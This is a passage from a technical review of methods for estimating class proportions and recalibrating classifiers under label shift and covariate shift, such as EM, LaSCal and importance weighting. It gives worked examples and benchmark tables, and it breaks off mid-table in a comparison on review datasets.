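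*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* proves that the true proportions are the only maximum if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities instead of hard decisions, is invertible. EM therefore cannot separate classes that the matrix equation cannot separate. If the matrix is not invertible, EM's answer depends on its starting point.

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) credits Tasche with the observation that EM finds the true proportions even if the class-conditional distributions change, as long as the ratio between them stays the same. This is a weaker condition than label shift. Suppose the same percentage of beetle and butterfly photographs in the target data are too blurred to judge, and a classifier developed on balanced data gives them all 50%. These photographs change the distribution of scores within each class, but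 they do not bias the estimate, because a score of 50% adds the same amount to the log-likelihood whatever the proportions.

### Why calibration on the source data matters

EM assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. Suppose the two-output classifier is overconfident and outputs 90% and 10% when the correct figures are 80% and 20%. EM then assumes that 90% of positives and 10% of negatives scored "high". To match the 32% of "high" scores in the target data, it estimates 27.5% positives instead of 20%, and it adjusts the probability for a "high" score to 77% instead of 50%. The matrix equation would still give 20% positives, because it doesn't use the classifier's stated probabilities.

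Testing the procedure on source data would not reveal this problem, because EM correctly returns 50% there. For classifiers of this kind, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* shows that the error is proportional to the size of the shift. The error also grows with the miscalibration.

Temperature scaling can repair this overconfidence because both outputs are off by the same amount in opposite directions. It cannot always repair a bias towards one class, because it applies the same temperature to every output. If the model outputs 90% for "high" but correctly outputs 20% for "low", a temperature of about 1.6 lowers the 90% to 80% but also raises the correct 20% to 29%.

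Alexandari and colleagues found such biases in practice. On unshifted CIFAR-10 images, the average predictions of temperature-scaled networks did not match the true class proportions. The researchers therefore add a constant for each class:

P(i | x) is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T + bᵢ),

where zᵢ is the raw score for class i, T the temperature and bᵢ the constant. They call this bias-corrected temperature scaling and fit T and the constants together on held-out labelled data. The best-fitting constants make the average prediction for each class equal its share of those data. In the example, a temperature of about 1.3 and a suitable constant correct both outputs. Vector scaling, an older method, goes further by also giving each class its own scaling factor.

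ECE can miss this kind of bias if it covers only the predicted class. Alexandari and colleagues note that earlier work had found vector scaling slightly worse than temperature scaling by that measure, yet vector scaling was among the best methods for estimating class proportions.

Alexandari and colleagues also change the source proportions that EM starts from and divides by, using the model's average predictions on source data instead of the share of each class among the labels. For example, the model with outputs of 90% and 20% averages 55% on source data where half the cases are positive. If EM uses 50%, it moves to 60% on those same data, although nothing has shifted. With 55%, it stays at 55%, so the ratio of new to old shares is 1 and the scores don't change. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM stays at its starting proportions only if they equal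 the model's average predictions.

The better choice may depend on the data. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, whose own method appears below, found that counting labels worked better for classifiers with no calibration or only simple calibration.

### Results on retinal and object images

The retinal images came from a public competition on diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye. Each photograph has a grade from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe). Alexandari and colleagues took an existing classifier and changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% or 90%, keeping the relative proportions of the other grades. They also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and two collections of object images, CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. For the object images, they drew the target proportions at random, and under the strongest shift a few classes usually dominated.

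The table gives the median squared error, averaged over classes, of the estimated ratios of new to old class shares. The results are for the largest samples tested, and the object columns show the strongest shift.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retina, 90% healthy | Retina, 50% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, no calibration | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 | 0.20 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.053 | 0.21 |
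| EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| EM, vector scaling | 0.0002 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| Best matrix method, any calibration | 0.0009 | 0.22 | 0.014 | 0.38 |

Without calibration, EM was worse than the best matrix method in three of the four columns. Correcting class-level bias made EM better in those three, and on CIFAR-10 it cut EM's error by a factor of more than 30. When half the eyes were healthy, calibration hardly changed EM's error, which was already about half that of the best matrix method. Under the mildest shift on CIFAR-100, however, a matrix method that penalises large changes was slightly more accurate than EM at the largest sample size.

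Bias correction also made the retinal predictions more accurate. EM without calibration raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points when half the eyes were healthy and by 1.6 points when 90% were. With bias-corrected calibration, which used 1,500 labelled images, the gains were 4.6 and 3.7 points. Some of the extra gain may come from the constants alone, since they can change which class the model predicts.

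The researchers created all these shifts by resampling images from one collection, so the label-shift assumption held exactly. Images from a clinic with a different camera would be a harder test.

### How EM relates to the matrix equation

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* explains why EM does better once the classifier is calibrated. Building a confusion matrix is a form of calibration. If 80% of the source cases that the model calls positive really are positive, replacing each of those predictions with 80% makes them calibrated by construction. Running EM on these coarse predictions gives nearly the same answers as solving the matrix equation. In the two-output example the answers are identical, because the original predictions contained no finer detail that the replacement could discard.

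With real classifiers, the replacement discards the difference between a score of 51% and one of 99%. In the paper's experiments, EM on the coarse predictions performed about as well as the matrix equation. EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling had between a tenth and a half of their squared error, depending on the shift. On simulated data, dividing the scores into more bins steadily reduced the error, but that simulation used the true probabilities. With limited labelled data, very fine bins would become unreliable.

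The paper proves that EM's estimate converges to the true proportions if the matrix is invertible and the classifier is canonically calibrated. Canonical calibration applies to the whole list of probabilities, so calibrating each class separately is not enough. For example, among cases given 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox, 60% must actually be cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes.

When these conditions hold only approximately, the error has two parts:

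error ≤ (1/σ) × (A / √m + B × calibration error),

where m is the number of target cases, and A and B are constants. The number σ measures how sharply the likelihood curves in its flattest direction, so classes that are hard to tell apart magnify both parts. Four times as many target cases halve the first part but do nothing for the second. In the overconfident example, EM would still give 27.5% after a million cases. The calibration error depends on how many labelled source cases there are, and on whether the calibration method is flexible enough to fit the model's mistakes.

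The early experiments by Saerens and colleagues fit this account. On artificial data with a true class proportion of 20%, EM estimated 22.0% after training on 1,000 cases and 24.9% after training on 100. Cutting the target sample from 1,000 to 100 cases raised the estimate only from 22.0% to 22.7%. These figures are averages over ten runs, so they show the bias but hide most of the random error that small target samples cause.

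### A single pass through the data

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose LEIP, a method intended to depend less on calibration. LEIP first counts the predicted classes among the most confident target cases. For each remaining case, from most to least confident, it corrects the prediction with the class proportions counted so far and adds the resulting top class to the count. Finally, it corrects all the predictions with the resulting proportions and counts the top classes once more.

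LEIP never averages probabilities, so it only requires the top class to be right after correction. The table compares the mean squared errors of the ratios, in thousandths, for LEIP and EM on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 labelled cases used for calibration.

| Calibration and shift | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling, strong shift | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling, mild shift | 1.15 | 0.33 |
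| Vector scaling, strong shift | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| No calibration, strong shift | 14.06 | 12.62 |

LEIP still benefits greatly from calibration. Without calibration, a matrix method had an error of only 3.85 under the strong shift. On MNIST with temperature scaling, LEIP was slightly worse than EM.

LEIP also assumes an accurate classifier, and its estimate can be wrong without one. In the two-output example, "high" cases remain more likely positive than negative even with the corrected proportions, and "low" cases remain more likely negative. LEIP's estimate therefore stays at the plain count of 32%, while EM's reaches 20%. LEIP's results on digits and CIFAR-10 may not carry over to problems where many cases are ambiguous.

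### Do the corrected scores improve?

As with the beetles, correcting the scores can make rare classes harder to find. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the classifier with the estimated proportions under strong shift, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall (the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes) fell considerably. Under milder shifts, accuracy barely changed.

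Alexandari and colleagues measured calibration only on unshifted data, but Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) measured it after the shift in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*. They classified Reuters news stories by topic, drawing 1,000 training and 1,000 target documents with random class proportions for each run. The table shows how EM changed three kinds of error, averaged over four types of calibrated classifier. The baseline for the error in class proportions is a plain count of predictions.

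| Number of classes | Error in proportions | Brier score | Calibration part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −44% | −33% | −76% |
| 5 | +13% | −10% | −20% |
| 10 | +50% | +40% | +83% |
| 20 | +133% | +92% | +222% |
| 37 | +251% | +125% | +364% |

With two classes, EM improved the results, and nearly all of the improvement came from calibration. With ten or more, it made all the results worse. Even with two classes, EM increased the error in the proportions by 73% when the classifiers were uncalibrated. Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only when the classifier is calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shift is substantial.

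The good results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the number of classes is not the whole explanation. Alexandari and colleagues had at least 7,000 labelled images for calibration alone, whereas 1,000 training documents across 37 topics provide an average of 27 per topic for both training and calibration. Esuli and colleagues also calibrated each class separately, which does not guarantee the canonical calibration that EM needs.

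EM can also fail because of how developers choose documents for labelling. In active learning, the classifier selects the documents people label next, for example those it is least sure about. In *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022) found that EM did not improve the scores of classifiers trained this way. They attribute this to the distribution of the selected documents, not to the size of the change in class proportions. Selecting documents by their content makes the labelled members of a class unrepresentative of that class, so the label shift assumption no longer holds.

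## Image classifiers in new domains: reweighting old labelled data

The matrix equation and EM both estimate the ratio of each class's new share to its old share, and the correction formula applies these ratios to the model's scores. A developer can also use the ratios to weight the labelled source cases, which statisticians call importance weighting. Counting some cases more and others less makes the source data resemble the target data, so the developer can measure calibration or fit a temperature almost as if the target data had labels. Importance weighting also extends to changes in the inputs themselves, such as a move from clip art to product photographs.

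### Target averages from source labels

Let g(x, y) be any quantity that depends on a case's input x and label y, such as 1 if the model gets the case right and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by the source probability of each case turns an average over the target data into a weighted average over the source data:

target average of g = source average of w × g, where w = P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y).

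In general, w is unknown because it depends on the target labels, but either of the two standard assumptions simplifies it. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class cancels out, leaving w = P_target(y) / P_source(y), one weight per class. Under covariate shift, the probability of the label given the input cancels out, leaving w = P_target(x) / P_source(x), which can differ for every input.

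In the two-output example, the share of positives falls from 50% to 20%, so the weights are 0.4 for positives and 1.6 for negatives. Applying these weights to 100 source cases gives the following counts.

| Source cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, "high" | 40 | 0.4 | 16 |
| Positive, "low" | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Negative, "high" | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Negative, "low" | 40 | 1.6 | 64 |

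The last column shows the target population. Half of its 32 "high" cases are positive, so a stated confidence of 80% is 30 points too high.

Weighting increases the random error in estimates. Suppose positives make up 2% of the source data and 50% of the target data. Each positive then has a weight of 25 and each negative a weight of about 0.5. In a sample of 1,000 source cases, the 20 positives carry half the total weight. One more mistake on a positive raises the estimated error rate by 2.5 percentage points, while one more mistake on a negative raises it by 0.05 points.

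A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 78 unweighted ones. Under the milder shift from 50% to 20%, they would be equivalent to about 735.

### Estimating calibration error under label shift

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, used class weights to estimate how miscalibrated a model is on unlabelled target data. They group the scores into bins, and for each class and bin they estimate

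frequency of the class in the bin = weight of the class × (share of source cases that belong to the class and fall in the bin) / (share of target cases that fall in the bin).

The numerator comes from the source data, and the denominator requires only unlabelled target data. In the two-output example, positives scored "high" make up 40% of the source data, and 32% of the target cases score "high". The estimated frequency for "high" is therefore 0.4 × 0.40 / 0.32, or 50%. For "low" it is 0.4 × 0.10 / 0.68, or about 6%. The average squared gap between these estimates and the stated 80% and 20% is 0.042, exactly the amount by which the correction formula lowered the Brier score in this example.

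The class weights are estimated with the methods of the previous two sections. A matrix method with a penalty that keeps it stable on small target samples gave the best results. Using the true weights improved the estimates further, so part of the remaining error comes from error in the estimated weights.

*LaSCal*, a later paper by the same team (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues), tests the estimator on microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contain tumours. The source data had five negatives for every positive. The researchers shifted the target data step by step until positives outnumbered negatives four to one. The estimate stayed close to the error computed with labels, although it varied more from sample to sample as the shift grew.

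With only 1,000 images in each sample, the estimate was too high, probably because random noise in a bin's frequency looks like a calibration gap even when there is none. The team considers an overestimate safer than an underestimate because it avoids false reassurance, and suggests that a reliable estimate requires about 4,000 images.

But the estimate can make the gap look too small when the label shift assumption fails. In the earlier example, negatives in the target data scored "high" 25% of the time instead of 20%, and the matrix equation gave 27% positives instead of 20%. The estimated frequency of positives among "high" cases is then 59%, when it is really 44%, so the estimated gap is 21 points when the true gap is 36.

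### LaSCal: choosing a temperature without target labels

LaSCal uses the estimator to recalibrate the classifier. It picks the temperature that gives the lowest estimated calibration error on the target data, whereas ordinary temperature scaling picks the one that best fits the source labels.

A single temperature can correct for label shift only to a limited extent. In the two-output example, it moves both outputs equally far towards or away from 50%, giving pairs such as 70% and 30% or 90% and 10%. Of these pairs, the original 80% and 20% has the lowest squared error on the target data, because the model is still right in 80% of cases. LaSCal would therefore leave the outputs unchanged, and the calibration error would stay at 0.042. The correction formula removes this error entirely using the same weights.

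However, LaSCal never changes which class the model predicts, so it avoids the drawback seen with the beetles, where correction made the program much less likely to predict the rare class. It can also help when the main problem is that a network's confidence scores are generally too high.

Popordanoska and colleagues compared it with other methods on four datasets, training four networks on each. The datasets were two CIFAR image collections, Amazon product reviews rated one to five stars, and iWildCam photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, limited to the 20 most frequent classes. The source data were imbalanced (in the CIFAR collections, the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest), but in the target data all classes were equally common. The table gives calibration error times 100, summed over classes, so figures are comparable only within a row.

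| Dataset | No calibration | Temperature scaling on source | EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal beat ordinary temperature scaling on all four datasets, but it clearly beat every other method only on CIFAR-100. That result is its least certain, because LaSCal's temperature there was much higher than those of related methods, which the team suspects is an effect of the optimisation.

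EM did slightly better on Amazon by this measure, which covers every class, but LaSCal did better on confidence in the predicted class alone. This fits the two-output example, where the best temperature made average confidence equal to accuracy but left each class miscalibrated.

The team also tested LaSCal on reviews by new customers and wildlife photographs from cameras at new locations, where the inputs had changed as well as the class proportions. LaSCal's average error was 3.18 on the reviews, compared with 6.56 for ordinary temperature scaling, and 14.41 on the photographs, compared with 17.54. Isotonic regression, an older method that fits a rising step function to the source labels and uses no target data, did better on the photographs, with an average error of 6.86.

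### Recalibrating first and correcting second

Source miscalibration and label shift are separate problems, so one can solve them with different data. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) shows that the ideal recalibration for the target data applies two functions in turn. The first maps the model's raw confidence to the correct probability on the source data, and the second adjusts that probability for the new class proportions.

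They fit the first function by sorting source cases by score, dividing them into bins of equal size, and replacing each score with the frequency of positives in its bin. Using too few bins groups together cases with different risks, while using too many leaves too few cases in each bin to estimate the frequency reliably. The best number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of labelled cases.

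Sun and colleagues' target sample has labels, but the method uses them only to estimate how common each class is. They argue that estimators of the class proportions that don't need labels, such as the matrix equation, would achieve the same rate of convergence. The method can therefore work without target labels, though their experiment did not test this version.

The experiment used an underconfident classifier, and the share of positives fell from 50% to 10%. It included 1,000 labelled source cases and 100 labelled target cases. The table separates calibration error from refinement loss, which is the information that binning discards. About 0.009 of each Brier score was unavoidable.

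| Method | Calibration error | Lost refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration on source data only | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| Shift correction only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Recalibration on target data only | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Source recalibration, then shift correction | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Recalibrating from scratch on the target data gave the worst Brier score, even though it used target labels. With 100 cases, each bin held at least 20 cases, so the ten or so positives shared a bin with at least as many negatives. The two-step method uses the target data only to estimate class proportions, which takes far fewer cases than estimating a whole curve. By the paper's bounds, cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 100 times as many target cases with the two-step method and about 1,000 times as many when starting from scratch.

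### Weights that depend on the image

Class weights are no longer enough under covariate shift. For example, among photographs to which a model assigns 80% confidence, it might be right on 85% of the sharp ones and 35% of the blurred ones. If 10% of these photographs are blurred in the source data, the model is right 80% of the time and looks calibrated, but its accuracy falls to 60% if half of them are blurred in the target data.

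The weights that correct for this are 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 for sharp photographs and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for blurred ones. The weighted accuracy on the source data is then 60%, as it should be. Real images don't come in two neat groups, so one has to estimate a weight for each image.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, do this with a second classifier, called a discriminator, which learns to tell source images from target images. It needs no class labels, because everyone knows which collection an image came from. By Bayes' rule,

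w(x) = (number of source images / number of target images) × P(target | x) / P(source | x).

If the source and target collections are the same size, a source image to which the discriminator assigns an 80% probability of being a target image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The procedure then fits a temperature on labelled source images as usual, but multiplies each image's loss by its weight. The same weighting works for other calibration methods.

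The accuracy of the weights depends on the discriminator's own calibration. A probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, and 99.9% gives a weight of 999, so slight overconfidence can let a handful of images dominate the fit. Pampari and Ermon list three remedies: dividing the weights by their average, pulling them all towards 1, or limiting how extreme they can be. Their experiments on real data used only the first.

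### The overlap condition

The source data must cover every kind of target input, a requirement called the overlap condition. If the source data in the example contained no blurred photographs, no weighting could recover the model's 35% accuracy on them. Each sharp photograph would get a weight of 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Dividing the weights by their average would turn them all into 1, and the estimated accuracy would be 85% instead of 60%. The division would also remove evidence of the missing overlap, since correct weights average 1 when the overlap is complete and these average 0.5.

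The source and target data can also overlap to varying degrees. If no weight exceeds some number W, the model's Brier score on the target data cannot exceed W times its score on the source data. When some target inputs are very rare in the source data, W is huge and this bound is too loose to be useful. Pampari and Ermon cite a related bound on the random error of the weighted loss. Their bound grows with the divergence between the two distributions.

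Two collections of high-dimensional inputs, such as images, may hardly overlap. Pampari and Ermon therefore compute the weights from a network's internal features instead of the pixels. In most of their tests, the network had learned features that look similar in both collections. This increases overlap and makes the weights less extreme, but does not make the two distributions identical, so Pampari and Ermon expect better calibration than without weights, but not perfect calibration.

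The estimate can also be wrong if the features no longer capture blur. The discriminator then cannot tell the collections apart, so all the weights are close to 1 and the estimated accuracy stays at 80%. This approach requires the probability of the label to stay the same given the features, which is different from staying the same given the image.

### Results of weighted temperature scaling

Pampari and Ermon first tested the method with known weights. They mixed two classes of CIFAR-10 images 1 to 4 in the source data and 4 to 1 in the target data, so the correct weights were 4 and 0.25. Ordinary temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.124 on the target data. The weighted version gave 0.030, almost as good as the 0.027 achieved with target labels. A change in class ratio is label shift, though Pampari and Ermon call it covariate shift. It is both only if each image determines its label with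 certainty.

Estimated weights were less successful. The researchers tested them on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, and weighting helped in six of the 12 possible moves from one style to another and hurt in the rest. The average ECE was 0.096 without weights and 0.098 with them. In the move from clip art to product photographs, for example, weighting lowered the ECE of temperature scaling from 0.079 to 0.064, while using target labels would have lowered it to 0.026.

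Weighting did help Platt scaling, a more flexible method that fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs and can change its predictions. Average ECE fell from 0.134 to 0.088, and ECE did not rise for any move between domains. This may be because a method with more parameters can fit the source data in ways that do not carry over to the new domain, leaving more error for weighting to correct.

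When the researchers added enough noise to known weights, the weighted method did worse than no calibration. It could also do worse than the unweighted version when there were very few labelled images. They conclude that the method's value on real data depends mainly on better estimates of the weights.

Two other methods from 2020 also build on weighted temperature scaling. Park and colleagues, in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine it with features learned to bring the two populations closer together. TransCal, by Wang and colleagues, is designed to reduce both the bias and the variance of weighted calibration. Popordanoska and colleagues tested both methods. On the Amazon reviews, the method of Park and colleagues had an error of 4.02, compared with 6.10 for ordinary temperature scaling. On the wildlife photographs, TransCal had an error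 of 14.67, compared with 17.33 for ordinary temperature scaling, and did marginally better than LaSCal. On CIFAR-100, however, TransCal's error was 56.37, nearly double the 28.54 of ordinary temperature scaling.

Those tests involved label shift, which neither method assumes, so they mainly show what can happen when someone applies a method to a kind of shift it wasn't designed for. The next section describes a 2025 comparison that covers both kinds of shift.

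### When covariate shift leaves calibration intact

Importance weighting tries to make the whole source distribution look like the target distribution. *Expectation Consistency Loss* proves that calibration requires less. Under covariate shift, the frequency of a class among cases with a given score is

P(y | score) = average of P(y | x) over the inputs x with that score.

The shift can change only the mix of inputs behind each score, so a given score means the same in both populations exactly when the average is the same in both. The paper calls this the expectation consistency condition.

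In the photograph example, accuracy on photographs scored 80% falls from 80% to 60%, so the condition fails. If the model were right on 80% of both the sharp and the blurred ones, the score would stay calibrated however the mix changed, even if a discriminator could easily tell the collections apart. A model that outputs the true probability for every input stays calibrated under any covariate shift, because all inputs with the same score have the same true probability.

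The paper gives an example with a miscalibrated model. The input is a single number x, centred on −0.5 in the source data and on 0.5 in the target data. The model outputs 1 − 0.25x², and the true probability of the class is 1 − 0.5|x|. At both x = −1 and x = 1, the model outputs 75% and the true probability is 50%. The target data contain more inputs near 1 and fewer near −1, but inputs scored 75% still belong to the class 50% of the time. The shift therefore makes the model's calibration neither better nor worse, and a recalibration fitted on the source data would work equally well on the target data.

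### Training a network to meet the condition

The condition involves the true probability P(y | x), which nobody observes. The researchers estimate it by adding a second output layer to the network and training it on labelled source images. They then group images by the network's ordinary confidence score. For each group, they take the difference between the second layer's average estimate on source images and its average estimate on target images. The expectation consistency loss is the average of these differences, weighted by the share of target images in each group. With perfect estimates, the group of photographs scored 80% would contribute a difference of 20 points.

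During training, the network minimises this loss together with its usual classification loss. This encourages it to give lower scores to the kinds of images it classifies less accurately, such as blurred photographs. Unlike temperature scaling, the method can therefore separate images that used to share a score. However, developers have to train the network with images from the new domain and cannot just adjust the outputs of a finished model.

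Training uses small batches of images, and random noise in a batch makes the two averages look further apart than they are. The method therefore keeps running averages for each group. This usually gave better calibration than computing the loss on each batch separately.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten and street-number digits, on PACS (a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and on sketches of ImageNet's thousand classes. They compared it with two weighting methods, TransCal and DRL (distributionally robust learning), and with PseudoCal, which blends images to create artificial target data. The table shows the ECE for some of the tests.

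| Target data and network | Temperature scaling | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | Consistency loss | Calibrated with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street numbers, LeNet-5 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.237 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| PACS photographs, ResNet50 | 0.209 | 0.222 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| PACS cartoons, Wide-ResNet50 | 0.252 | 0.237 | 0.084 | 0.162 | 0.076 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 0.537 | 0.327 | 0.271 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.015 |

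On PACS and the ImageNet sketches, the new method had a lower ECE than both weighting methods in all 15 pairings of target data and network. Its lead over PseudoCal was often small, and PseudoCal did slightly better in one of the digit tests. Accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most. The comparison does not include Pampari and Ermon's method or that of Park and colleagues.

These tests are difficult for importance weighting because hardly any photographs look like sketches, so the overlap condition almost fails. The new method avoids enormous weights, but it still depends on what the source data cover. Its second output layer is trained only on source images, so its estimate of P(y | x) for a sketch unlike any of them is an extrapolation. Errors in these estimates don't matter if they cancel out within a group, but if the estimates are generally too high for sketches, the loss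 can be small while the scores remain miscalibrated. This may partly explain why the ECE on the ImageNet sketches is still 0.129, almost nine times the ECE with target labels.

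## Customer reviews: the methods compared under two kinds of shift

Most tests of recalibration methods use the kind of shift the method was designed for. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) tests methods designed for label shift and methods designed for covariate shift under both kinds of shift. The comparison also includes methods from the neighbouring fields of quantification, which estimates class proportions, and accuracy prediction, which estimates how often a classifier is right on unlabelled data.

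### Three equivalent problems

Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect method for calibration, quantification or accuracy prediction would also solve the other two. The two-output example illustrates the arguments. In it, the share of positives has fallen to 20%, and 32% of the target cases score "high". The calibrated scores are 50% for "high" and about 6% for "low".

The average calibrated score equals the proportion of positive cases. For example, half the cases with a calibrated score of 50% are positive, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them. Here, 32% of cases have a calibrated score of 50% and 68% have a score of 6%, so the average is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.06, or about 20%.

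One can get calibrated scores from a perfect quantifier by applying it separately to each group of target cases that share a score. It would find that 50% of the "high" cases are positive, so the calibrated score for those cases is 50%.

Calibrated scores also give the accuracy. Positive predictions are right 50% of the time and negative predictions 94% of the time, so overall accuracy is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94, or 80%. In the other direction, a perfect accuracy predictor would return 50% for the predicted positives and 94% for the predicted negatives. Half of the first group and 6% of the second are therefore positive, so positives make up 20% of all cases. Combining these steps gives the remaining links.

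### Why a real method is not an oracle

The proofs rely on an oracle, a hypothetical method that gives the right answer for any set of cases, including cases chosen by score. Real methods give the right answer only when their assumptions hold, and choosing cases by score can break those assumptions.

In the example, the adjusted count correctly estimates that 20% of all the target cases are positive. When it is applied only to the "high" cases, all of which score "high", the estimate is (1 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 133%. For the "low" cases it is −33%. The correct answers are 50% and 6%. Label shift holds for the whole sample but fails within each group, because grouping cases by score changes the distribution of scores within each class, so it no longer matches the source data.

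Moreo still builds calibrators this way, to see how well they work in practice. The procedure divides the target scores into five bins and runs a quantifier on each. It then adjusts the estimates so that they never fall as the score rises, smooths them across neighbouring bins, and interpolates between bin centres.

One of these quantifiers, probabilistic classify and count (PCC), averages the classifier's scores. Earlier work found it accurate under covariate shift if the classifier is well calibrated. As a calibrator, PCC leaves the scores almost unchanged apart from the smoothing, because the average score in a bin is close to the scores already there.

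### DMCal and PacCal

Moreo also proposes two new calibrators based on quantification methods for label shift. DMCal uses the same mixture as the matrix equation, p × H⁺ᵢ + (1 − p) × H⁻ᵢ, where H⁺ᵢ and H⁻ᵢ are the shares of source positives and negatives in bin i. It chooses the p that brings this mixture closest to the histogram of target scores. It measures closeness by the Hellinger distance, which for histograms A and B is

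√(1 − Σᵢ √(Aᵢ × Bᵢ)).

The distance is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they have no bins in common. The calibrated value for bin i is then the share of positives in that bin of the fitted mixture:

p × H⁺ᵢ / (p × H⁺ᵢ + (1 − p) × H⁻ᵢ).

In the two-output example, p = 0.2 reproduces the target histogram exactly, and the score for "high" becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. Unlike the correction formula, DMCal uses the scores only to sort cases into bins, so it would also return 50% for an overconfident model that output 90% for "high". Moreo uses eight bins, with the same smoothing and interpolation as before.

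PacCal is based on a version of the adjusted count that uses average scores. With m₁ and m₀ for the average scores of positives and negatives in the source data, the estimated share of positives is

(average target score − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

In the example, this is (0.392 − 0.32) / 0.36, or 20%. Because the formula is linear, correcting every score and then averaging gives the same result as correcting the average. PacCal therefore corrects each score separately.

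This gives the right average, 20%, but impossible probabilities of 133% for "high" and −33% for "low". When scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1, PacCal passes them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into that range. The scores become 79% and 42%, and their average rises to 54%.

A more basic problem is that the linear correction uses only m₁ and m₀, which come from the source data. It therefore assigns the same value to "high" whatever the target proportions are, although the correct value depends on them and falls from 80% to 50% in this example.

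### Accuracy predictors as calibrators

The comparison includes three accuracy predictors. One is average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target cases above that threshold.

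DoC (difference of confidence) predicts accuracy from average confidence, using a regression fitted to many samples of source data drawn to imitate the expected shift. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) uses linear equations based on label shift to estimate how many cases of each class receive each prediction, then calculates accuracy from these counts.

Moreo turns an accuracy predictor into a calibrator by applying it to six bins of scores. The calibrated score is the estimated accuracy in bins above 50% and one minus that accuracy in bins below 50%. ATC is poorly suited to this because it estimates 100% accuracy for any bin entirely above its threshold and 0% for any bin entirely below it. These errors can balance out over a whole sample but not within a bin.

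### The experiments

For covariate shift, Moreo used three collections of reviews labelled positive or negative. IMDb has fairly long film reviews by users, Rotten Tomatoes has short ones by professional critics, and Yelp has reviews of businesses. Each collection served as source data for the other two, giving six pairs. For each source, Moreo fine-tuned the classification layer of the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

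Each pair had 100 test sets of 250 reviews, which changed gradually from all source reviews in the first set to all target reviews in the last. All three collections contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so each class made up 50% of every test set, apart from sampling noise.

Some of these moves were much harder than others. RoBERTa trained on Yelp was right on 94% of Yelp reviews but only 74% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. When trained on IMDb, it was right on 85% of IMDb reviews and 87% of Yelp reviews.

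The label-shift experiment used ten tabular datasets instead of reviews, with 1,473 to 5,473 cases each, and four kinds of classifier. For each of the 100 test samples, Moreo picked a share of positives at random between 0% and 100%, then drew 250 cases to match it, so the label-shift assumption was guaranteed to hold.

Moreo's main measure is a version of ECE that squares the gaps. It is multiplied by 100 here, so a value of 1 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The measure is noisy for samples this small. With 250 cases in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could average about 1.0, because the share of positives in each bin varies by chance. A constant forecast of 50% uses only one bin, so it would average about 0.1 on the balanced reviews. Moreo also reports Brier scores, which are safer to rely on for the reviews.

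### Results on reviews

The table gives Brier scores by source collection, averaged over two target collections and three language models. "Bias-corrected EM" is EM after bias-corrected temperature scaling.

| Method | Designed for | Trained on Yelp | Trained on IMDb | Trained on Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | No shift | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.171 |
| Park and colleagues | Covariate shift | 0.131 | 0.160 | 0.195 |
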